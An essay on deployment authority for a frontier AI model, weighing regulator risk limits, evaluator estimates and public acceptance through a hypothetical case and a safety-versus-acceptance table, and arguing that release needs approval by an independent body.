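Imagine a frontier model that can carry out long tasks on users' computers. After public hearings, a regulator has ruled that the chance of such a model causing an incident that kills more than 50 people must be below one in 100,000 a year. Independent evaluators estimate the chance at one in a million for a safe version of the model and one in 1,000 for an unsafe version. Real estimates would be much less certain. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide such cases by themselves, and recommend that companies rely mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities.

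Whether a system is safe enough depends partly on who has the authority to set the acceptable level of risk. Evaluators can estimate a risk, but they have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) finds that the people who assess legal AI systems often decide for themselves how much risk the benefits justify. Surveys such as Noetel's in Queensland can help a regulator choose a limit, but a company that chose its own limit would have a conflict of interest.

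The release of an AI system is authorised if a body with the power to refuse it has given people the important facts, heard their objections and answered them. A poll can help that body learn what people object to, but it cannot replace the body's decision.

| | The public accepts the model | The public rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | Release it once the independent body has approved it | Wait until the body has answered the objections, then follow its decision |
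| The model is unsafe | Do not release it | Do not release it, and hear the objections again after any repair |

If the model is safe and 80% of people accept it, the review can be short. The company should still wait for the review before releasing the model, because the other 20% may include everyone the model would disadvantage. It should also keep taking complaints after the release, since acceptance can change once people have used the model.

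If instead the model is safe but 65% of people reject it, the body should first find out why. Some may have noticed a fault that the evaluators missed, which would reopen the question of safety. Others may fear losing their jobs. A limit on deaths does not cover that harm, so the body has to decide whether to deal with it. It might, for example, approve the release on condition that no employer uses the model to dismiss staff without a human review. Still others may object only that the company has no right to release such a model. The body should explain its decision to them, but it may still approve the release.

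If no such body exists, the release is unauthorised no matter how safe the model is. The company could promise to obey an outside panel, which would be better than deciding alone. But if the company created the panel, the panel's authority would still come from the company, which is also the weakness of Meta's Oversight Board.

The company should not release an unsafe model even if 80% of people accept it. Adults may take risks with their own lives, as smokers do, but a majority cannot accept a risk of death for the minority or for people in other countries. The company should also check whether people knew about the one-in-1,000 estimate when they approved. It might still let informed volunteers test the model in a closed setting if the danger is confined to them.

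If a model is unsafe and the public rejects it, it fails on both safety and acceptance, and a repair may fix only the first. The company can find out by asking people again after the repair. If 80% opposed the unsafe version and 60% still oppose the repaired one when they know about the repair, most of the opposition did not depend on the danger that the company fixed. The company then has a safe model that the public rejects, and it needs the independent body's decision before releasing the model.
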